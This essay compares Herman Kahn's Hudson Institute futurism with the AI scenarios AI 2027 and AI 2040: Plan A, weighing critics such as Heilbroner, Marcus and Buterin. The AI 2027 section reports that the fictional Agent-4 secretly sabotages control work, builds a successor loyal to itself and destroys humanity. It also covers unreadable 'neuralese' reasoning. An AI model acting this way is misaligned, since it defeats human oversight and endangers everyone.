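# Criticisms of Hudson Institute futurism and whether AI scenarios repeat its blind spots

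## Hudson Institute futurism, AI scenarios and how to compare them

Futurology is the attempt to study the future systematically, using forecasts, models and scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts of how a possible future could come about. The field took shape after the Second World War. Its most famous practitioner was Herman Kahn (1922–1983), an American nuclear strategist who in 1961 co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation in New York State. His best-known work of futurology is *The Year 2000* (1967), which he wrote with his Hudson colleague Anthony J. Wiener. Critics at the time complained that the Hudson futurists saw the world through an American and Cold War frame, trusted technology too much, overlooked social change and included too few kinds of people among their writers.

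Long-range scenarios have since come back into fashion, with artificial intelligence as their subject. A frontier AI scenario is a dated narrative of how the most advanced AI systems develop and what follows. The two most prominent are *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026). Both lead to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Both scenarios resemble Kahn's work in having a small group of authors, trend lines, an interest in war games and a year in the title. Whether they also share Hudson's blind spots is harder to judge, and depends on how each text came about and what its authors meant it to do.

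### From nuclear strategy to the year 2000

Kahn made his name in the 1950s at RAND, where he studied how a country might fight a nuclear war and recover from one. RAND began as the research arm of the US Air Force when the Air Force controlled the country's nuclear arsenal. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes the Hudson Institute as Kahn's own "high-class RAND", and it soon employed at least 80 people. Kahn continued for a while to publish on nuclear strategy and advise the Department of Defense, then turned to long-range forecasting in the mid-1960s. *The Year 2000* brought together five years of Hudson's forecasting work. B. Bruce-Briggs, Kahn's biographer and occasional co-author, called the book the fundamental text of futurology.

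The book also had a client of sorts, the Commission on the Year 2000. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences set it up after Lawrence K. Frank, a social psychologist and retired foundation official, wrote to the Academy's president in January 1964 proposing an "Agenda for the Year 2000". The commission had some thirty members and was led by the sociologist Daniel Bell. Frank hoped for a new social philosophy, but Bell's aims were more practical. He was appalled that the Kennedy and Johnson administrations had "discovered" poverty, air pollution and failing schools as if nobody had seen them coming, and he wanted the country to have earlier warning and more options.

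The Commission first met in full in October 1965. Its members decided they needed baselines, a set of likely and possible developments to use in arguing about policy. Kahn, who was a member, took on the job with his Hudson associates, while Fred Iklé, Wassily Leontief and others wrote papers on the pitfalls of forecasting.

Two publications came out of this, and people confuse them. One is the Commission's collective volume, *Toward the Year 2000*, which appeared in the summer of 1967 as an issue of the Academy's journal, *Daedalus*. It contains papers by some two dozen authors, including a 28-page chapter by Kahn and Wiener. The other is Kahn and Wiener's own book. The titles were so similar that the chapter's first note announced the forthcoming book as *Toward the Year 2000* too.

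Some of the most famous reviewers, including the economist Robert Heilbroner, were criticizing the Commission's volume rather than Kahn's book, so their criticism counts against Kahn only where it fits his chapter in it. For example, the complaint that futurists cared too much about gadgets is unfair to Bell but at least arguable against Kahn. Bell opened the volume by mocking the press for that preoccupation, and argued that, even with its new gadgets, the America of 2000 would be more like the America of 1967 than different from it. Some seventy pages later, Kahn and Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations.

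### How *The Year 2000* works

Kahn and Wiener thought that the pace of change had made experience a poorer guide to policy. They also thought that engineers tended to exaggerate a new technology's effects on society, while people steeped in the cultural heritage relied too much on continuity. They wanted a way to separate what changes from what continues, and the *Daedalus* chapter gives a short version of their method.

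Kahn and Wiener began with the multifold trend, a list of thirteen long-running tendencies in Western societies, most of which they traced back hundreds of years and expected to last at least until 2000. The list includes secular culture, economic growth, urbanisation, the growing capacity for mass destruction, and the declining importance of primary occupations such as farming, fishing and mining. They expected work to move into services, and then into services for other services, which they called quaternary occupations. They concluded that private business would stop being the main source of innovation, since governments, professions and nonprofit bodies employ many of those workers.

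Next they applied the method to the past. They sketched what a sensible person might have projected in 1900, a confident world of Western empires, parliaments and progress. Then they listed what had actually happened by 1933 and by 1966, including two wars that devastated Europe, the fall of five dynasties, the Depression, Fascism, the atom bomb and the end of the colonies. They conceded that probably nobody speculating in 1900 or 1933 would have foreseen most of it, yet went on to project the next thirty-three years themselves.

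Kahn and Wiener called their projection surprise-free, meaning a baseline in which present trends continue without major shocks, adjusted for whatever they had good reason to expect. For example, carrying forward the growth rate of the time gave a world population of 7.2 billion in 2000. Their surprise-free figure was 6.4 billion, and the actual population was about 6.1 billion. They excluded a long list of events from the baseline, including invasion, revolution, depression, new mass movements and a Chinese economy growing at 10 per cent a year.

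In the book they explained that a surprise-free projection might be more probable than any rival and still have a probability of much less than one in a hundred. They also expected at least one historical turning point over several decades. Critics who treat the baseline as a plain prediction have therefore misread it, though the authors invited the misreading by basing nearly everything else on it.

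Kahn and Wiener's list of one hundred innovations was bolder. They thought almost everyone would call the first twenty-five progress, the next twenty-five were controversial, and the last fifty were interesting in themselves and showed how easy it was to fill such a list. Number 81 is personal pagers, "perhaps even two-way pocket phones". Number 19, in the supposedly uncontroversial group, is human hibernation for hours or days. In 2002 Richard Albright had eight experts rate every item, and they judged about 45 per cent accurate.

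How bad that is depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote in the book that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. They then listed twenty-five "less likely" innovations, which they gave even odds, give or take a factor of five. The upper end of that range is five to one, or 83 per cent. Muehlhauser reasoned that if the less likely items could have a probability as high as 83 per cent, Kahn and Wiener must have thought the first hundred were even more likely, and so were hugely overconfident. He also noted that several items are too vague to score and that nobody polled other experts in 1967, so there is no baseline for comparison.

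Finally, Kahn and Wiener describe a "Standard World" built from the surprise-free projection and eight "canonical variations" on it. The variations fall into three families: more integrated, more inward-looking, and in greater disarray. One inward-looking variation has "an eroded democratic morale and some Communist dynamism". The variations differ in the politics among the powers, but economic growth and population follow much the same ranges in all of them, and none has a large central war, even those in greater disarray.

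### *AI 2027*

AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, tells one story month by month, with a fork near the end, whereas Kahn and Wiener described several possible worlds side by side. The story begins in mid-2025 and follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. *AI 2027* measures the effect with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of work with AI yields as much progress in algorithms as a week and a half without it. In the story the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September. China steals the weights (the trained parameters that make up a model) of OpenBrain's Agent-2 in February 2027. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it are running. It has also developed goals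 its makers did not intend, and researchers find signs that it is secretly sabotaging work meant to keep it under control. A whistleblower tells the *New York Times*. A joint committee of officials and executives then has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind.

In the "race" ending, the committee keeps going. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and the AI systems gain the trust of both governments, then wipe out humanity once they no longer need people. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee pulls Agent-4 back and OpenBrain rebuilds from models whose reasoning humans can read. People stay in control, but only the very few on the committee, which now directs the superintelligence. *AI 2040*, by the same writers, later summed up their prediction as "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power".

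The authors wrote the story one period at a time, asking at each point what would come next, until they reached an ending. Then they discarded that draft and started again. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, role-playing games in which participants act as governments, companies or AI systems. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable. They wrote the race ending first, as the outcome they found most plausible, and then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

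They state their purpose without hedging: the goal is predictive accuracy, and neither ending is a recommendation. Up to the end of 2026 they mostly extended straight lines for computing power, algorithms and test scores, much as Kahn and Wiener extended population and output. After that the methods part company. Kahn and Wiener removed the shocks from their baseline, whereas the *AI 2027* authors built their plot around one, the moment when AI research starts to feed on itself. They warned that this stretch was far less predictable and could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. (They have since stressed that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.)

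### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The second scenario, *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project released on 9 July 2026, starts from a similar predicament, but governments respond differently. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop racing. According to the announcement (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), this agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, explains how it works in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find an estimated 98.5 per cent of the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side may inspect. Companies publish their research but not their model weights. Training speeds up again in the early 2030s, under a capability limit that the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they hold the limit at roughly the level of the best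 human minds and put AIs at that level to work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to want what its makers intend. Governments give the AIs the final say over such things as nuclear weapons only once the AIs are demonstrably trustworthy, around 2040.

Money stops being scarce along the way. A "citizen's dividend" of $25,000 a person in 2033 reaches $1.6 million two years later.

Some of this would have been familiar at RAND. To deter cheating, China and the United States each build their new data centres where the other could seize them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, each is expected to destroy its own chips before the other's troops arrive. A reader's digest of the scenario, *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* (2026), quotes the passage that names this arrangement "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction".

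The AI Futures Project argues that a full halt would be hard to sustain because treaties decay. Alexander points to the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, which lasted a few decades and then lapsed. Whoever hid the missing 1.5 per cent of chips could also in time build something dangerous with them, and training a dangerous system gets cheaper every year. The project still treats a full halt, which it labels Plan S, as a serious alternative, and compares it with three other courses the United States might take.

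The scenario took its six authors most of a year. They drew on tabletop exercises, Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI, and conversations with company experts, policymakers and national security specialists. They wanted to test their own proposal with what they call scenario scrutiny, which means describing in detail a world in which a policy succeeds and seeing where the story stops making sense. Alexander adds that Kokotajlo meant it as a minimum standard against which voters could measure a politician's plan for AI.

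Plan A states in bold type that it is a recommendation. It forecasts what would follow if governments adopted the plan, but does not forecast that they will. Alexander acknowledges that this requires a fiction in which America makes only good choices while every other country behaves as it really would. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending the right course even to an audience that would probably not listen.

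Kahn and Wiener wrote all eight of their variants, whereas the AI scenario writers wrote few and asked outsiders for more. The *AI 2027* team planned to offer thousands of dollars in prizes for rival scenarios. The day after *AI 2040* appeared, Larsen (2026) called for a large set of competing scenarios, some predictive and some prescriptive, in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*.

### Rules for a fair comparison

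Any account of the future leaves out nearly everything, so a critic looking for omissions will always find some. Three questions help make a fair comparison between Hudson Institute futurism and AI scenarios.

1. Did the critics' charge hold for the Hudson text? Kahn and Wiener sometimes discussed the very thing that critics accused them of missing.
2. Does the AI text show the same omission? A similar tone or a similar circle of authors is grounds for suspicion, but the omission has to be there on the page.
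3. Did the omitted thing matter? For Hudson this means asking whether it changed events after 1967. For the AI texts, whose decisive years lie ahead, it means asking whether the scenario's conclusion would change if the authors put the missing thing in.

The answers lead to one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Recurs | The charge held for Hudson, the AI text has the same gap, and filling it would change the scenario's conclusion. |
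| Recurs in part | The gap is in one AI text but not the other, or the authors raise the matter and then let it affect too little of the story. |
| Does not recur | The charge never held for Hudson, or the AI authors deal with the matter, or filling the gap would leave the conclusion standing. |
| Cannot yet be told | The answer turns on events that have not happened or evidence that nobody has collected. |

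The rule also has to distinguish a blind spot from a wrong guess. A blind spot is something that mattered and that the forecasters could have known, but that their method or their circle kept out of the text. Kahn and Wiener's forecast for China was a wrong guess. They expected the country to be only partly industrialised in 2000, and thought its return to its old eminence unlikely or at best an open question. From the late 1970s its economy grew at close to 10 per cent a year for some three decades. They had considered this possibility and judged against it: they named that growth rate among the surprises they were setting aside, and noticed that the economies of Chinese communities elsewhere in Asia were already growing at about 8 per cent. It would have been a blind spot if the chapter had never mentioned the possibility of such growth, even though anyone could have looked up the 8 per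 cent figures.

By the same standard, if superhuman AI arrives in 2031, *AI 2027* will have been wrong about a date that it openly described as uncertain.

A specific, declared assumption deserves credit that a general disclaimer does not. Kahn and Wiener's remark that surprises were bound to happen covers every possible omission, so it excuses none in particular. *AI 2040* states that it assumes a wise American government, so an incompetent one is not a blind spot in the scenario, though the assumption may still be the weakest part of the plan.

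## Checking what the scenario credits to technology

Critics who said that Hudson's futurists trusted technology too much were treating three beliefs as one. The first is that inventions will arrive roughly when the forecaster expects them, the second is that technology will shape the period more than politics, culture or conflict will, and the third is that the results will mostly be good. People can hold any of these beliefs without the others. In *AI 2027*, the technology arrives early and drives most of what happens, and in one of the two endings it kills everyone.

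Kahn and Wiener held a moderate version of each claim in 1967. They forecast when their hundred innovations would arrive, projected growth rates that varied little whatever happened in politics, and expected almost everyone to welcome at least the first quarter of the list. The strong version of the claim about causes is technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts to it. This view gives a forecaster a reason to leave out social conflict.

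### Heilbroner's questions about growth

Robert Heilbroner attacked the claim about value in his review of the Commission on the Year 2000's volume, published in The New York Review of Books in September 1968. "Growth is assumed to be a self-evident benefit for society," he wrote. He allowed that it might be, but complained that the contributors never asked what growth would do to capitalism.

Heilbroner reasoned that Western economies had always relied on a large number of people without property, who had to take the jobs on offer. Kahn and Wiener projected that in 2000 an American family with two children would have an income of between $16,000 and $64,000, at a time when the median family had less than $9,000. This raised the question of whether people that comfortable would still do unpleasant work for ordinary wages. Heilbroner noted complaints that young people were already avoiding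 many lower-middle-class occupations that paid well. He thought a market society might have to find some way other than wages to get such work done.

Heilbroner traced the omission to Bell, who had written that many of the country's problems came from its being a national society, where a change in one place quickly affects all the others, rather than from capitalism. The contributors accordingly treated the market as a neutral way to send land, labour and capital to wherever they earn most. Heilbroner saw it as an institution tied to the existing distribution of income, and therefore harder to steer towards public goals.

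This criticism applies less to Kahn and Wiener than to most. In *The Year 2000* they expected the middle class to become less devoted to work in a post-industrial society, and the market to play a smaller part. But their growth figures did not reflect these changes, so the criticism still partly applies.

Heilbroner's worry about work was wrong, at least for the period he was discussing. The share of American adults who were working or looking for work reached its record high of about 67 per cent in 2000, largely because so many women had taken jobs. His point about distribution has held up better, since the richest Americans' share of national income rose between the late 1970s and 2000, though economists dispute by how much.

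He objected less to the claim about causes. Population, technical knowledge and the universal commitment to growth, he wrote, exert "tremendous hydraulic pressures" that push society in more or less foreseeable directions. When he turned to timing, he was scathing about Kahn and Wiener's list of innovations. He said they might be right about even their wildest items, but the predictions had only amusement value because readers could not see why the two had chosen them. Critics of the AI scenarios have made much the same complaint.

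### *The Next 200 Years*

By the 1970s Kahn was facing a more serious attack on growth. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) reported on a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and businesspeople. It concluded that growth on its existing course would hit the planet's limits within a hundred years. The team also added technological fixes to the model, such as abundant energy, recycling, pollution control, higher farm yields and better birth control, but growth in the model still ended before 2100.

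Kahn replied in *The Next 200 Years* (1976), written with his Hudson colleagues William Brown and Leon Martel. They saw their own time as the middle of a four-hundred-year passage from poverty to wealth. In 1976 the world had 4.1 billion people producing about $1,300 each a year. For 2176 they projected 15 billion people producing $20,000 each, or $300 trillion a year. They allowed for a factor of two either way in population, three in output per person and five in total output. Starting from about $5.5 trillion, the central projection requires growth of only 2 per cent a year.

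*Doomsday Criers & Technocrats*, a review in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, quotes Kahn's replies to his opponents from an interview of the time. He called the Club of Rome's picture of the future "almost unbelievably childish". He blamed the energy shortage on bad pricing, since natural gas sold for twenty cents per thousand cubic feet when it should have cost a dollar. He said population would level off by itself at 10 or 15 billion before 2100, and that the way to slow its growth was to make poor countries richer. He attributed the panic about overpopulation to class interest, because the upper classes lose their servants and their privacy when everybody else gets rich.

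He also answered people who worried about the gap between rich and poor countries. He argued that if rich people make $2,000 each and poor people $200, and both double their incomes in a decade, the gap grows from $1,800 to $3,600, but the poor are delighted. The arithmetic is right, but he assumes that poor people's incomes grow at the same rate as everyone else's, which his opponents doubted. The remark about class interest is weaker still, because it concerns the motives of the people making an argument, not the argument itself.

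The reviewer, writing in a libertarian magazine, liked Kahn even though he had spent his career advising the government. The reviewer found some of Kahn's views debatable but wanted more futurists like him, and instead criticized futurology as a profession. Forecasters, the reviewer argued, had presented an old trade as a science, and the gloomy ones did best because gloom gives officials a reason to plan everything. The reviewer left readers to judge for themselves whether Kahn's numbers were better than the Club of Rome's.

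Half a century later, Kahn's forecasts on population and food have held up better than his opponents'. The United Nations' 2024 projections show world population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, near the bottom of his range, and the mass starvation that some of his opponents expected has not happened. The strongest evidence for his opponents is global warming, which came with the growth he defended.

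Kahn's optimism was also mostly about material things. He told the interviewer that the risk of serious war was rising again, partly because people had stopped worrying about it, and he thought China and Japan might use nuclear weapons on each other. He also foresaw a crisis of values in the middle classes. So Hudson's claim about value was never as simple as the critics made out, although Kahn thought the advantages of more growth were "probably overwhelming".

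### What drives the plot of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* does not assume that the results will be good. One ending is extinction, and in the other a small committee directs a superintelligence. When the scenario came out, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that even if AI companies succeed in aligning their systems, power will by default pass to a double-digit number of tech oligarchs and members of the executive branch, in what "could still fairly be described as technofeudalism". Heilbroner had criticised Hudson's futurism for not discussing how economic power shapes the future. The AI writers make that question central, so they do not repeat the fault.

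The claim about causes is different, because a single process drives most of the plot. AI systems help write better algorithms, which produce AI systems that write still better ones. The scenario does include limits on this loop. It attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and half to growth in computing power, and the loop speeds up only the algorithms. When OpenBrain's algorithmic research runs at ten times its normal speed, overall progress is therefore only about five times faster. Experiments also require computer chips. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at thirty times human speed, but its algorithmic progress is only four times faster.

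Two techniques make the advance to Agent-3 possible. One is iterated distillation and amplification. The company uses far more computing power than usual on each answer, by letting a model think for longer or by running many copies and keeping the best result. It then trains a new model to produce answers of that quality with much less computing power, and repeats the process. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, learned in a similar way.

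The other technique is what AI 2027 calls neuralese. A language model that reasons in text passes its thoughts forward through written words, and each word or fragment of a word carries only about 17 bits of information. Feeding the model's internal numbers straight back into it could carry over a thousand times more, but humans would not be able to read them. AI 2027 acknowledges that this might not happen on its schedule. It says that if the first AIs to automate AI research still think in mostly honest English, people will notice misalignment much more easily and the story will be more hopeful.

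People make the decision at the fork, and a different decision leads to a different ending. Before that, though, officials mostly react to the latest model, so the criticism about causes partly applies to the scenario. How much this matters depends on whether the loop would be as fast, and the rest of the world as slow, as the authors think.

### Whether the technology arrives on time

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, argued in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, soon after the scenario was published, that its authors had ignored their field's record of broken promises. He gave three examples. In 2012, people were told they would have driverless cars by 2017. In 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, a system for making phone calls on a user's behalf, which never fully materialised. In 2023, companies said that hallucinations, the false statements that language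 models make with confidence, would be gone in months.

Marcus also called the scenario a house of improbable longshots. He imagined eight necessary steps with a 5 per cent chance each, and multiplied them to get a probability of about four in a hundred billion. The result depends heavily on the 5 per cent figure. At 80 per cent per step, the chance of all eight happening would be about 17 per cent. Marcus treated the steps as independent for simplicity, but they are not, since an AI that can do all the coding makes several of the later steps more likely. He also conceded that if a step came late, the rest of the timeline would move back. That is an argument for a later date, and he thought the delay would be "years if not decades".

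His complaint that the authors gave no mechanism for each new agent is partly fair, because they say very little about the algorithmic advances behind Agent-4. But he dismissed neuralese with "whatever that is", even though the authors had explained it at some length and cited an experiment by researchers at Meta.

Early results slightly favoured Marcus. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that events were moving at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted. They had expected the best AI to score 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue, however, reached about $20 billion a year, above the predicted $18 billion.

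The scenario's 65 per cent grade depends on which measures one counts. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Progress on this measure almost exactly matched the authors' central model, but was only 66 per cent as fast as their published curve, which turned out to contain an error. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the grade came mostly from benchmark scores and data centre construction. AI's contribution to speeding up AI research, which the whole plot depends on, was 17 per cent of the predicted level. The forecasters' side replied that revenue had since passed the scenario's figure.

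By July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their grade to about 75 per cent. In August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90 per cent.

Even before publication, Kokotajlo's median date for AI research taking off had moved from 2027 to 2028, and Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Over the following winter the authors moved their estimates later, then earlier again. The table gives their median dates for full coding automation, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for software. The April figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

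| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

A bigger jump followed in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. By this they mean an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only an even chance before 2029. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

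The main reason was a report from METR, which estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and his co-authors worked out that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Their own model had missed this. Less than three months before, even Kokotajlo's version of it gave less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November.

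The measure that lagged furthest in February was therefore ahead of schedule in November. Some of that change is real acceleration, but some may reflect how hard the measure is to estimate. Earlier in 2026, a METR study found that AI made software developers only 4 to 20 per cent faster. METR thought this estimate was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April, said that AI made them about four times faster. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times its historical rate. At the bottom of that range, AI would have contributed a modest speed-up of about 1.2 times.

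The forecast draws on evidence besides METR's report. Extending the recent rate of progress, with no further acceleration, predicts a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027. The slowest of the simple methods, based on what staff say about their own productivity, gives mid-2028.

Other people changed their minds too. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

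Marcus was right that agents would not be speeding up AI research much by the end of 2025, but he wrongly expected one missed step to delay everything by years or decades. Eleven months later the step had arrived and the authors were back at their original date. If they had allowed for the field's history of delays, as he wanted, a discount of 10 to 30 per cent would have been about right on the August figures. Kokotajlo, by contrast, argues that people have repeatedly said deep learning was about to hit a wall, and that researchers have overcome every barrier those people named within a couple of years (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026, summarising an interview with him for *The 80,000 Hours Podcast*).

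It is too early to tell whether superhuman AI will arrive in 2027, but after the developments of 2026, the objection that this timing is absurd no longer holds.

### Rivals, defences and slow adoption

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a different objection in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He was willing to grant fast progress, but found it implausible that the leading AI would gain almost godlike powers within a few years while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stayed about the same. Even the scenario's race ending has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin thought that a world with such good medicine should also be able to filter its air, detect new viruses quickly and secure its computers, which would make it much harder to kill everyone with a bioweapon. He also thought people could have their own AIs to protect them from manipulation.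 Buterin still favoured slowing the development of superintelligence, but he wanted governments to spread defensive technology widely and was wary of putting one power in charge.

In the story, OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind it, and DeepCent is two months behind at the fork. In July 2027 OpenBrain sells the public a cheap version of Agent-3, which people use for remote work, video games and companionship. Outside testers find that after some extra training, the model can help amateurs make biological weapons. The main protection is that it runs on OpenBrain's servers and is very hard to trick.

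Whether defenders could keep up depends on how much the loop speeds up algorithmic research. At fifty times the old pace, a two-month lead equals about eight years of ordinary research, until returns diminish, and a defender two months behind is hopelessly outmatched. At about 1.7 times, the November 2026 figure, the same lead equals little more than three months, and Buterin's objection is very strong. The objection will be properly tested only if the loop speeds up much more.

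The authors have since moved somewhat closer to his view. One principle of *AI 2040* is to let other companies and countries catch up with the leader. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, and that it would be much better for the world if they automated them last. The disagreement is about whether technology spreads widely by default or only when governments require it.

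Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, applies a similar argument to the physical world. Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, complains that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and then cover the killing in two or three vague paragraphs. Kaveh argues that moving enough material around the planet to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that it is hard to prepare a worldwide attack without anyone noticing. The problem with materials is a good objection, and better software does not solve it. The objection about secrecy is weaker, because in the race ending the AIs have won the trust of both governments and do most of their building in the open.

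Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most general case that AI will change the economy slowly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published in the same month as *AI 2027*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Adoption moves at the speed at which institutions change. Factories took some forty years to get much out of electric power because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slower still in areas such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous. Even if AI's abilities improved rapidly, the economy would therefore not change as quickly.

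The slow-adoption objection is a strong argument about hospitals and factories, but it has less force against the plot of *AI 2027*, because the feedback loop needs only one customer, the AI company itself. The company can use its models for its own research as soon as they are ready, without waiting for regulators, retraining a workforce or rebuilding a factory, and according to METR, AI is already making a difference in this work. The objection has most force at the end of the race story, when the AIs need factories and robots, and against the later scenario, which makes specific predictions about the economy.

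### An economy that doubles every year

*AI 2040* describes a slowdown, but its economy still grows far faster than any large economy ever has. According to Rodriguez and Cox, output grows by about 85 per cent in 2032–33, and countries then limit themselves to one doubling a year by capping computing power and trading permits for it. At one doubling a year, the fiftyfold growth that Kahn and his colleagues projected over two centuries would take less than six years. By 2036–37, only 8 per cent of Americans in the scenario have jobs.

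This claim about causes is far stronger than any Hudson made, and it comes with a claim about value. Kokotajlo expects people's material needs to be more than met, with cheap goods and new homes built by robots, but he finds the social effects harder to predict and calls them "bewildering and scary". He also puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if governments adopt the plan. "We're not exactly de-growthers," he told Semafor, adding that people have to avoid the risks to enjoy the abundance.

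Heilbroner asked who would do the unpleasant jobs once everyone was comfortable. In the scenario, AIs and robots do them, so no one has to be pushed into work, but wages no longer provide most people with an income. The scenario therefore replaces wages with the citizen's dividend. This avoids the omission Heilbroner complained of, but most people's livelihoods now depend on a payment from the state, and they benefit from growth only as long as the state keeps paying.

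Economists mostly doubt the growth forecasts. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) are "extremely bullish on AI" and think that the explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They suggest 4 or 5 per cent as a reasonable baseline, which would already be massive. At 5 per cent, an economy doubles in about fourteen years.

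Other models also project growth well below an annual doubling. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), writing for the Anthropic Institute, modelled three scenarios for the years to 2030. AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth in the modest scenario. Growth reaches 15 per cent a year only in the extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, from Kahn's old employer RAND, compares a world of autonomous AI agents with one that uses AI only as a tool. The agents add an average of 3.8 percentage points a year to growth, enough to make the economy nearly four times larger by 2045.

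A serious argument on the other side starts from full automation. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses data on what each American industry buys from the others to calculate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and concentrated on making more machines. By this calculation, the economy could double in about a year, even with no other improvement in technology and after allowing for construction delays and resource depletion. If people consume a fair share of the output, doubling takes about two years.

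These results are compatible. The calculation gives the maximum growth rate of an economy that is already fully automated, while Moll and Imas are concerned with how long it takes to get there. *AI 2040* requires both a very high maximum and a very quick transition, with growth close to that maximum only six or seven years from now. The AI gains of 2026 make the maximum more relevant than it was, but they are little evidence of how long the transition will take, because that depends on building factories, robots and power stations.

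Revenue is the best early evidence, and it is mixed. AI companies' sales have grown at least as fast as the forecasters expected, which counts against the strongest versions of the argument that adoption will be slow. But the $20 billion a year that OpenAI was earning at the end of 2025 was less than a tenth of one per cent of American output. Gains in capability have not answered the objection about slow adoption, and if growth is still at 5 per cent several years after AI has matched human experts, the scenario will contain the mistake that Narayanan and Kapoor warned about.

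## Checking which countries make decisions

In a typical Cold War forecast, the United States and the Soviet Union made most of the decisions. Other countries appeared as prizes, markets, or latecomers that would eventually reach the stage the United States had already reached. Hudson's critics said its futurists had applied this picture to the whole world up to 2000. The United States and China are the main actors in *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, so both scenarios are open to the same criticism.

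The pace of the technology also affects how many governments have time to act. Hardly any would if AI research sped up fiftyfold within a few months, but many would if the same change took ten years.

### Catching up with the Americans

In *The Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener gave their critics an unusually clear target by calculating how long each country would take to reach the income per head that Americans had in 1965. They assumed that each country's income would grow at a steady rate. Japan would need 22 years, China 101, Brazil 130 and Indonesia 593. The Indonesian figure assumes that an income of about $100 a head grows at 0.6 per cent a year until it reaches the American level of about $3,600.

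The table doesn't allow for Indonesians who might want a different future, and it assumes that a country's growth rate is permanent. (Adjusted for its lower prices, China has roughly reached the mark in sixty years.) The table rested on a theory of history that the economist Walt Rostow set out in *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), subtitled "A Non-Communist Manifesto". He argued that every society passes through the same stages on its way to mass consumption. In *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World*, a history of the field, Jenny Andersson (2012) describes American forecasting as a form of this theory. Its backers wanted a rival to Marxism that could also predict the course of history.

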